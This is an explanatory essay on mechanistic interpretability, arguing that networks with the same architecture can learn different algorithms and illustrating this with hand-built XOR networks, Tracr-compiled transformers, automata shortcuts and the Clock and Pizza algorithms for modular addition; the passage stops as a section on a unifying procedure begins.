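# Why a shared architecture does not guarantee shared learned algorithms

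## What an architecture fixes and what training decides

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the network's fixed design: its layers, their sizes, how they connect and which operations they apply. Training sets the weights, the numbers inside the layers that determine what the network computes. Two networks can therefore have the same architecture but no weights in common, and researchers have to find out case by case whether they reach their answers by the same procedure. This question matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's internals how it produces its behaviour. The analysis is slow and most studies cover only one network, so researchers would like their findings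 to hold for others.

### Layers, weights and training

A layer consists of units, or neurons. In the simplest case, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The units' outputs for a given input are the network's activity. A representation is a pattern of activity that encodes the input or an intermediate result, and a feature is a single property that the network represents. For instance, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in an image classifier that each respond to curved lines at a particular angle. Often a feature corresponds to a direction in the activity, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons, rather than to a single neuron.

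The curve neurons also show how weights implement a computation. Each one takes input from simpler curve neurons in an earlier layer. The weights from neurons tuned to a similar angle are positive and lie along the shape of the curve, while those from neurons tuned to the opposite angle are negative. A circuit is a subset of components, like this one, that together carry out an identifiable task.

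Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on examples, measures its error with a formula called the loss, and calculates for every weight how a small change would affect that loss. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

Gradient descent repeats this step many thousands of times. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, not how the network arrives at them. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

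The random seed is a number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Changing the seed produces different weights even when the architecture and data stay the same. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) therefore identifies a trained model by its architecture, initial weights and training data. Two models with the same architecture may still differ in the other two.

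The transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models, makes the division concrete. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each, the residual stream. Every layer adds to that list twice. If h stands for the residual stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

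output = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head has weight matrices that turn each token's numbers into a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at one position against the keys at others, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. It expands the list of numbers, applies a function such as ReLU, and shrinks the list again.

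The architecture fixes all of this, including the size of every matrix, but training sets the matrix entries. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 144 attention heads that are built identically but do quite different things after training. In many language models, one head attends to the immediately preceding token, and another uses the result to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The architecture does not specify this pair, which researchers call an induction circuit.

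### Four meanings of "the same model"

People call two networks "the same model" when they share an architecture, share weights, behave alike, or run the same learned algorithm. Only sharing both architecture and weights guarantees the other two, because the networks are then copies. Two networks with the same architecture can learn different algorithms, even if they behave alike.

A learned algorithm is the step-by-step procedure by which a trained network gets from input to output, described above the level of single weights. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use a task that shows what this means. The network receives a list of n numbers and must decide whether it contains each of 1 to n exactly once. One method sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, …, n. Another only looks for duplicates, which is enough as long as every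 number lies between 1 and n, because a list of n such numbers without a repeat must contain them all. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures of these two broad kinds into transformers by hand and generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate for lists of ten. (The architectures varied, so the exercise illustrates different algorithms for one task, not different algorithms in one design.)

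The methods give different answers only on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain. For n = 3 and the list 1, 2, 4, sorting gives the right answer, no, but a search for duplicates finds none and gives the answer yes.

*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks equal behaviour as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, since infinitely many procedures produce any given table of inputs and outputs. Cognitive scientists had earlier asked whether a computer model that reproduces human answers also reproduces human thinking. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture.

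More testing of outputs does not always distinguish two mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a one-way chain of units that has exactly the same output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell the two apart. Also recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Because the two systems are wired differently, this result is not evidence about networks that share an architecture, but it does show that matching outputs do not guarantee matching computations. In practice, researchers often know only that two networks have similar accuracy, which is weaker evidence than matching outputs because the networks may make errors on different inputs.

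The opposite case, one algorithm in different weights, is easy to produce. Write two successive layers as W₂·f(W₁·x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and f acts on each unit separately. Now shuffle the units of the middle layer with a reordering P and undo the shuffle on the way out:

(W₂P⁻¹)·f(PW₁·x) = W₂·f(W₁·x)

Reordering the units in a middle layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, can move most of the network's weights without changing what it computes. A middle layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings.

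It is harder to settle how detailed a description should be to count as "the algorithm". Sun and Toneva argue that defining an algorithm without choosing a level of abstraction leads to absurd conclusions about which algorithms are equivalent, and they prefer to speak of interpretations relative to a level. Some disagreements over whether two networks "do the same thing" are disagreements over which level to use.

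### An inference in four steps

Two models with the same architecture can learn different algorithms, so an inspector who understands one does not necessarily understand the other.

1. The networks have the same architecture, so the same operations are available to both.
2. The same operations are available, so both learn the same algorithm.
3. They run the same algorithm, so it sits in the same place and takes the same form in each.
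4. Place and form agree, so inspecting one network tells you about the next, and all of them are equally readable.

The chain is a reconstruction of a tempting line of thought, not a quotation. Some of its steps are much stronger than others, and different kinds of evidence apply to them.

Step 1 is true and useful. Transformers have standard parts, so software can refer to those parts by standard names. With the *nnterp* library (Dumas, 2025), researchers can write code for an intervention once and run it on more than 50 model variants. Architecture also affects which solutions training finds. According to *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026), recurrent networks that must memorise sequences learn to hold the items in something like separate slots, while recurrent networks with an added external memory learn a mechanism that resembles keeping track of a position.

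An architecture can influence which algorithm a network learns without guaranteeing it. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) distinguish between generic and specific interpretations. An interpretation is generic if it applies to every network with a given architecture, whatever its weights, and specific if it depends on the weights of one network. Engineers sometimes design an architecture so that its layers mirror the steps of a known algorithm, but according to Zhang and colleagues, ordinary training can still move the weights to values with no clear relation to that algorithm. Because the architecture alone does not prevent this, they start training from weights that implement the algorithm and limit how far those weights may move.

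The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2, which makes two claims that need separate tests: that many algorithms fit into one architecture, and that training finds more than one of them. Proofs and hand-built networks can establish only the first. Many architectures can approximate practically any function, and *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* grants that a task might then have every imaginable solution. But it also observes that trained networks often resemble the brain, and so do not settle on just any solution. To see which algorithms training finds, researchers fully reverse-engineer small networks, or repeat a training run with only the seed or the data changed.

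Step 3 fails if read literally, as the shuffled layer shows. The same holds for the attention heads within a transformer layer. Trott notes that their order is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models. For a looser reading, Trott proposes five respects in which circuits in two models might correspond: the function they perform, the point in training at which they appear, their position, their relations to other components, and the region of weights or activity they occupy. He regards only function as strictly necessary. *What, Where, and How* (2026) similarly distinguishes the concepts for which a network develops circuits from the depth at which it processes them, and reports, from just two models, that the concepts carried over but the depth did not. Comparisons of neurons and circuits across models are the main evidence on this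 step.

Step 4 claims both that findings and tools carry over between models and that the models are equally easy to read, and either claim can fail without the other. Whether a finding or tool carries over has to be tested directly. It may carry over even where step 3 fails, if someone can translate between the models; *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports successes of this kind using a learned map from one model's activity to another's. Two networks might also run the same algorithm while one is much harder to read because it stores its features in overlapping directions (superposition). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the transfer of both methods and conclusions across models as unresolved.

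### The universality hypothesis

Although a shared architecture does not guarantee shared algorithms, some researchers defend the related claim that separately trained networks learn similar features. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether networks that perform equally well have learned largely the same features or "radically different sets of features that happen to perform similarly". They trained four image classifiers of one design on the same images, changing only the random starting weights. The networks reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They had a core of features in common, but some features appeared in only one network. Olah and colleagues later made a broader claim, "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," but called it speculative and their own evidence for it anecdotal.

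The universality hypothesis, in its usual form, is that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives a narrower version, in which "similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits".

Both versions depend on more than architecture. The bare inference from architecture needs some condition on data, because a transformer trained on chess games and one trained on French novels may have identical architectures. According to universality, networks converge because they face the same problem and that problem favours certain solutions, so they may not even need a common architecture. Olah and colleagues drew their examples from image classifiers with several architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and VGG19. Such evidence supports universality but gives no particular support to the idea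 that architecture produces the agreement.

The hypothesis has weak and strong versions, but writers disagree on how to define them. For Barez and colleagues, weak universality means that models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, possibly in different internal codes, and strong universality means that the representations themselves converge. These correspond roughly to steps 2 and 3. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves use the terms differently. Their strong version holds that all models necessarily arrive at certain basic building blocks. In their weak version, features depend on task, data and architecture, so models under similar constraints develop similar features. A result that supports weak universality in one sense may not be evidence for or against it in the other.

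### Why an overseer cares

Anyone who has to vouch for a model, whether a developer's safety team, an outside auditor or a regulator, needs to know how many models one inspection covers. Sun and Toneva describe the attractive case, in which a small model demonstrably runs the same algorithm as a large one, so an inspector can study the small one and save most of the cost. Olah and colleagues compare the best outcome to a periodic table of features, which researchers would compile once and consult for every model. If universality is mostly false, they write, the field would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

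*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying how training produces behaviour, observes that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically do not know whether it also exists in the larger GPT-2 medium, or in the same model trained from another seed. An overseer who assumes that it does may approve a model that uses a different procedure and gives different answers on inputs nobody tested.

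European rules already give architecture some weight. *Annex XI* (2024) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to state "the architecture and number of parameters" in their technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex 12* lists the same item among the information for companies that build on a model. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act requires independent outside evaluation, but a provider can claim an exemption by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that judgement depends on comparable benchmark results and on similarity in other characteristics, such as architecture. The code does not claim that similar models share an algorithm, and two models can have the same architecture and behave similarly on benchmarks while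 computing their answers differently.

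## Proofs and hand-built networks that put many algorithms in one architecture

To show that one architecture can implement several algorithms, it is enough to write down different sets of weights and work out what each set computes, without training a network. A network with two inputs, one output and two hidden ReLU units between them is small enough to check by hand.

### Two ways to compute XOR

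The output of this network is

y = v₁·ReLU(a₁x₁ + b₁x₂ + c₁) + v₂·ReLU(a₂x₁ + b₂x₂ + c₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and the other eight symbols are weights. (The weights c₁ and c₂ are constants that the units add to their sums.)

Let each input be 1 for true or 0 for false, and choose weights that make the hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The first unit then holds the number of true inputs, and the second is 1 only if both are true. Changing nothing but v₁ and v₂ now gives three different logical functions:

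AND (both inputs true) = h₂

OR (at least one true) = h₁ − h₂

XOR (exactly one true) = h₁ − 2h₂

Different functions obviously need different weights. But the same eight weights can also produce XOR by a second method. The version above counts the true inputs and subtracts 2 if there are two of them. The other version compares the inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

One unit is active when the first input is larger and the other when the second is larger, so the output is the distance between the inputs.

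| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Counting: hidden units | Counting: output | Comparing: hidden units | Comparing: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks agree on all four binary inputs but disagree on the last two rows. XOR is not defined for those inputs, so neither network is wrong. The networks disagree everywhere in the square whose corners are the four binary inputs, except along its edges.

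The hidden layers also encode different information. The counting network has a unit that responds exactly when both inputs are true. In the comparing network, both hidden units are zero whether the inputs are both true or both false, so the two cases cannot be told apart from the hidden layer.

If the training data consist of the four binary inputs, both networks have zero error. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is then zero, so gradient descent leaves both networks unchanged.

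A wider network, with four hidden units, can blend the two methods by multiplying the counting half's output by p and the comparing half's by 1 − p, then adding the results. This network computes XOR correctly for every value of p, but its output at (0.5, 0.5) is p. Whether it implements one algorithm, two, or a different one for each p depends on the level of description.

### Weight changes that leave the algorithm alone

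Reordering the hidden units changes a network's weights but not its algorithm, as with the shuffled layer in the previous section. A layer of 512 units can be ordered in 512! (about 10¹¹⁶⁶) ways.

ReLU units also allow rescaling. For any positive number k, ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z), so

v·ReLU(ax₁ + bx₂ + c) = (v/k)·ReLU(kax₁ + kbx₂ + kc)

In the counting network, for example, −2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals −0.2·ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10). Every weight of that unit has changed by a factor of ten, but the output is the same for every input. Any positive factor works in place of ten, so each hidden unit has infinitely many equivalent settings. Similarly, doubling an attention head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves every attention score unchanged.

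No combination of reordering and rescaling can turn the counting network into the comparing one, because both operations preserve the output on every input and these two networks differ at (0.5, 0.5). Likewise, if two larger networks give different outputs on any input, they differ by more than these symmetries. But networks that match on every input can still use different procedures. Because reordering and rescaling change a network's weights without changing its output, comparing two networks weight by weight is nearly useless until someone has matched up their units and scales.

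### Programs compiled into transformer weights

Choosing weights by hand soon becomes impractical for anything larger than XOR, but a programming language makes it manageable for transformers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language that contains only operations a transformer layer can perform. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Select and aggregate operations correspond to an attention head. Each position selects other positions and receives the average of their values. If a position selects the first two of the values 10, 20 and 30, it receives 15. One can use a RASP program to work out the minimum number of layers and the maximum number of heads that a transformer needs to run it.

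Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights. One of their examples computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each can take. It translates each operation separately into an MLP or attention block from a hand-engineered library, then assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Each variable gets directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

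The compiled network for this program has a residual stream of 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, one marks whether the token is an x, and one holds the running fraction. The network has four layers: an attention layer that does nothing, an MLP that detects x, an attention layer that averages over the tokens so far, and an MLP that does nothing. Tracr includes the idle layers because its transformers always begin with attention and alternate between attention and MLP layers.

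A second program sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each token, the first attention layer and first MLP count how many tokens are no larger, which determines that token's position in the sorted list. The second attention layer moves the tokens to those positions, and the last MLP does nothing. This network has the same sequence of layers as the letter-counting network, but its layers perform different computations.

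Tracr fits the width and other sizes to each program, so the two networks have different architectures until they are padded to match. The padded design has a vocabulary and input length that cover both programs, takes the larger of the two networks' sizes in every dimension, and fills the unused places with zeros. Since layers only add to the residual stream, a layer or head with zero weights changes nothing. This relies on Tracr leaving out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in ordinary transformers. The same padding works for any finite list of programs that Tracr can compile, and Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the original RASP paper. It also works for several programs that solve one task, such as the permutation detectors of Sun and Toneva. A single transformer design that is large enough can therefore run any of these programs, depending only on its weights.

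### Shortcuts through a sequence of steps

Theory can also show what kinds of algorithm fit into a transformer. Much of this work concerns finite-state automata, machines with a fixed number of states that read one symbol at a time. The next state depends on the current state and the symbol:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where q is the state, σ the symbol and δ the transition rule. A simple case is parity, which asks whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The machine has two states, even and odd, and changes state whenever it reads a 1.

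Three methods can determine whether the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1 has an odd number of 1s. A step-by-step method updates the state after each digit, giving odd, even, even, odd. A tree method combines neighbours first. The pair 1, 1 leaves the state unchanged and the pair 0, 1 flips it, so together they change it from even to odd. A counting method adds up the 1s, gets three, and checks whether three is odd.

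These methods need different numbers of layers. A transformer that performs one step per layer needs as many layers as there are symbols. The tree method halves the number of pieces each round, so it needs seven rounds for 100 symbols. Counting needs one layer, in which one attention head averages over all positions and the MLP converts the result to odd or even. A transformer with 100 layers therefore has enough layers to use any of the three methods on sequences of 100 symbols.

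Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. They proved that every finite automaton has a tree-style shortcut of moderate width. A large class of automata, which they call solvable, also has shortcuts whose depth does not grow with sequence length. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to break these automata down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that can reset. A third construction handles a walker on a line of cells with a wall at each end. It finds the walker's most recent visit to a wall and needs only two layers, however long the line is. Liu and colleagues describe these solutions as following "multiple, mutually incompatible paradigms".

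They then trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, to simulate 19 automata on sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, at least one network got more than 99% of new sequences right. These figures are for the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable, so they don't show how well a typical run does. With at most 16 layers, the networks could not have used a separate layer for each of the 100 steps.

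Identifying which shortcut each network had learned was harder, and the authors did not claim that the networks matched their constructions. On the walker task, they found attention heads that picked out the walls. On parity, the errors suggest that the network counted the ones. Zeros and ones were equally likely in the training sequences, so only about one sequence in a thousand had more than 65 ones. Accuracy fell on sequences with unusual counts, as one would expect if the MLP had learned odd and even only for the counts it had seen. A recurrent network trained on the same task made no such errors, and neither did a transformer trained to write out intermediate states and attend mostly to recent ones. Two algorithms that agree on typical sequences gave different answers on rare ones, much as the XOR networks do at (2, 0).

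*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) later derived a better way to recognise these algorithms from inside a network. Under the tree method, each position has combined the last 2ˡ symbols after l layers. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity, should therefore read off the correct state for the first 8 positions at layer 3 and the first 16 at layer 4. Under the step-by-step method, the probe would gain only one position per layer.

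Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, reversed the direction of Tracr by rewriting small trained transformers as RASP programs. They then used interventions to find a short part of the program that was sufficient on its own. For networks that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, the method often recovered a simple, readable program. This is direct evidence that training can produce the kind of algorithm that people had put in by hand, at least in small networks and on formal tasks.

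### What a fixed depth rules out

An architecture also rules out some algorithms, so an inspector who knows the architecture knows something about every network built to it. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass through a fixed-depth transformer can do no more than a class of logic circuits called TC⁰, a result that *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates. The depth of these circuits stays constant as the input gets longer, and their size grows only polynomially. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, they may use majority gates, which make counting possible in one layer. The theorem assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. It holds for all weights, so training cannot remove this limit.

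Keeping track of five objects through a long series of rearrangements is probably beyond the limit. Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer of fixed depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can do this for sequences of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and that complexity theorists generally assume is larger.

Fixed precision imposes a limit that does not depend on such an assumption. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that transformers of fixed depth and fixed precision stay within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates, even if their width grows polynomially. Complexity theorists have known since the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity, so these transformers cannot compute it at every length, whereas one layer is enough if precision can grow. The counting method fails at fixed precision because storing a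 count of up to n takes about log₂ n bits.

These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. A particular transformer may still solve the five-object task up to some maximum length, and Liu and colleagues trained networks that did so for sequences of 100. A shared architecture therefore guarantees some shared limits, but several algorithms can still fit within them.

Architecture also makes some solutions easier to learn than others. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presented rearrangement tasks as computer code with print statements that occasionally revealed the state. Linear recurrent networks, which update a running state by a linear rule at each step, learned the tasks if their design allowed state tracking, but transformers failed. For transformers, the length of the shortest RASP program for a task seems to be a useful guide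 to how easily they learn it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced a restricted version of the language, RASP-L, based on the idea that short programs describe functions a transformer can easily represent. Transformers tended to handle new input lengths on tasks with short programs and to fail on others.

### Which algorithm training will find

Training may not find a short program even when one exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a small transformer might find such a solution by chance, but that a large one with random starting weights would tend to mix many computations chaotically until one of them began to improve performance. Parity does not fit neatly with the rule linking short programs to learning, since it has no short program in RASP-L, yet the paper's own theory predicts that some ordinary transformers can learn it.

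A network may be able to represent far more than it can learn. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) explains that a transformer with hand-set weights that writes out intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. But Kraus and colleagues proved in 2026 that, under standard conditions, the functions such a transformer can learn in a way that extends to longer inputs are all in TC⁰, a much more limited class.

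Even light training can move a network away from the algorithm built into it. Lindner and colleagues compressed their sorting network by training a single matrix that squeezed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze all the other weights and penalised any departure from the original activity at each layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original had a separate direction for each place a token could move to, while the compressed version appeared to store the place as a single number. The compressed network still found each token's place and then moved it, but someone searching for the original directions would not have found them.

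The training data can matter as much as the architecture. Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on the five-object task while hiding some of the intermediate states. The same weights still solve the task, but when enough states were hidden, the transformers could fail to find a good solution, while a recurrent network still succeeded. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes linking formal results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field. Similarly, the algebra in the XOR example shows that counting and comparing both have zero loss on the four binary inputs, but not how often training from random weights would end at either.

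## Modular addition and the dispute over how many algorithms networks learn for it

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number n, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock, so 6 + 8 = 2 modulo 12. Researchers have used this task more than most to study which of several possible algorithms a network learns, the question that the XOR example left open. The mathematics is well understood, and the task is small enough to check a network on every possible input.

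A network for this task receives a and b as two tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and the network's design does not encode that 7 comes after 6. The network outputs a score for every possible answer c from 0 to n − 1 and predicts the answer with the highest score.

### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, and it generalised only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

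The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a sits on a circle at the angle

w·a, where w = 360° × k/n

With n = 12 and k = 1 this is the ordinary clock face. With k = 5, each hour moves the hand by 150° instead of 30°, so the same twelve numbers appear around the circle in a different order. The embedding stores the position as the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and MLP layers then combine the coordinates of the two numbers with the standard formulas for adding angles:

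cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights rotate the result back by each candidate answer:

score of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the right answer scores 1.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost one full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the scores from several frequencies therefore separates the right answer from the others. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

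Their evidence came from the network's weights and from interventions. The matrix that turns MLP neuron activations into scores had almost no content outside ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

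They then repeated the run with four other seeds. All four networks learned to add angles, but each had its own set of three or four frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, none of which were among the original network's five.

A difference in frequency is a weak reason to say that two networks learned different algorithms. If the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant converts any frequency into any other and keeps the sums correct. The number of frequencies a network uses matters more, since it affects how much higher the network scores the right answer than the wrong ones.

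### The Clock and the Pizza by hand

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks place numbers on a circle but then do something other than add their angles. They named angle addition the Clock and the alternative the Pizza.

To find 8 + 6 modulo 12, the Clock places 8 at 240° and 6 at 180°. It adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The angle addition formulas require the network to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by proportions that depend on the input, whereas an MLP has only weighted sums and ReLU.

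The Pizza needs no such multiplication:

1. Place both numbers on the circle, again at 240° and 180°.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction 210°, at a distance of 0.87 from the centre.
3. Double the angle of the midpoint. Twice 210° is 420°, or 60°, so the answer is 2.

Doubling the midpoint's angle works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. For the sum 2, this line runs from 30° to 210°. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30° and the midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°, but doubling either angle gives the same direction, 60°. Each answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

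In coordinates, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

and the resulting score is

score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends only on how far apart the two numbers are.

ReLU units can approximate the doubling because the absolute value |z| equals ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A similar expression approximates sin 2t. For 8 and 6, Zhong and colleagues' example circuit produces the coordinates 0.32 and 0.61, which correspond to an angle of about 63°. The hours are 30° apart, so 2 is at 60°, and the approximation is accurate enough to select it.

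| Pair | Right answer | Clock: angle | Clock: score of right answer | Pizza: midpoint direction | Pizza: score of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 60° | 1 | 30° | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 2 | 60° | 1 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 2 | 60° | 1 | 210° | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 240° | 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 300° | 1 | none | 0 |

The scores in the table, calculated from the two formulas, show that the Pizza algorithm fails when the inputs lie on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which has no direction. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so averaging makes the two pairs indistinguishable even though their sums are 8 and 10, and every candidate answer scores zero.

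With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, although some come close. For modulus 59, the midpoints nearest the centre are only 0.03 from it. A network can compensate by running several Pizzas at different frequencies, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another.

### Evidence from trained networks

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for modulus 59. Their main comparison involves two one-layer networks. One has ordinary attention. In the other, attention is constant, so it simply adds up information from the two tokens in a fixed way. Both networks had circular embeddings and learned the task. (The paper calls the constant-attention network Model A and the ordinary one Model B; a sentence in its fourth section swaps which is the Pizza.)

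Two measurements separated them. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The responses should be identical in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two embeddings, and should generally differ in the Clock, where each number's effect depends on the other number. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the ordinary one.

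Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference almost determines the score, as the Pizza formula predicts. The constant-attention network had a value of 0.17 and the ordinary network 0.85.

Reducing the embeddings to a single circle made the contrast clearer. The constant-attention network then failed completely at certain differences between a and b, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. This network got 32.8% of pairs right with only one circle and 99.7% with its three main circles, so most of its accuracy came from combining several imperfect Pizzas.

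To see where one algorithm gives way to the other, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention:

attention used = rate × learned attention + (1 − rate) × constant attention

Zhong and colleagues trained networks at random attention rates between 0 and 1, first with a fixed width of 128 and then with widths from 32 to 512. Networks with circular embeddings learned Clocks above a sharp threshold in the attention rate and Pizzas below it. This threshold rose as the networks got wider. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does less for attention, whose proportions remain single numbers. Some networks near the threshold may be hybrids, with some circles acting as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

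The attention rate is part of a network's architecture, and at rate 0 the network has no learned attention. The main contrast therefore compares two architectures and does not test whether one architecture learns two algorithms. Each run in the sweep also used a newly drawn rate, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the random starting weights from those of the settings.

There is much less evidence that the algorithm varies when the settings are fixed. With ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues obtained a circular network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a Pizza by both measures. Ordinary attention does not rule out the Pizza, but this was one network, found "after several tries", and they do not report what the others had learned. In another network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared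 early in training and gradually faded. Nanda and colleagues trained networks from five seeds, which learned different frequencies but the same general method.

The division into Clocks and Pizzas also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer runs that reached perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings. For networks with two, three and four layers, the figures were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%.

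### One procedure at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clocks and Pizzas are two ways of carrying out one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

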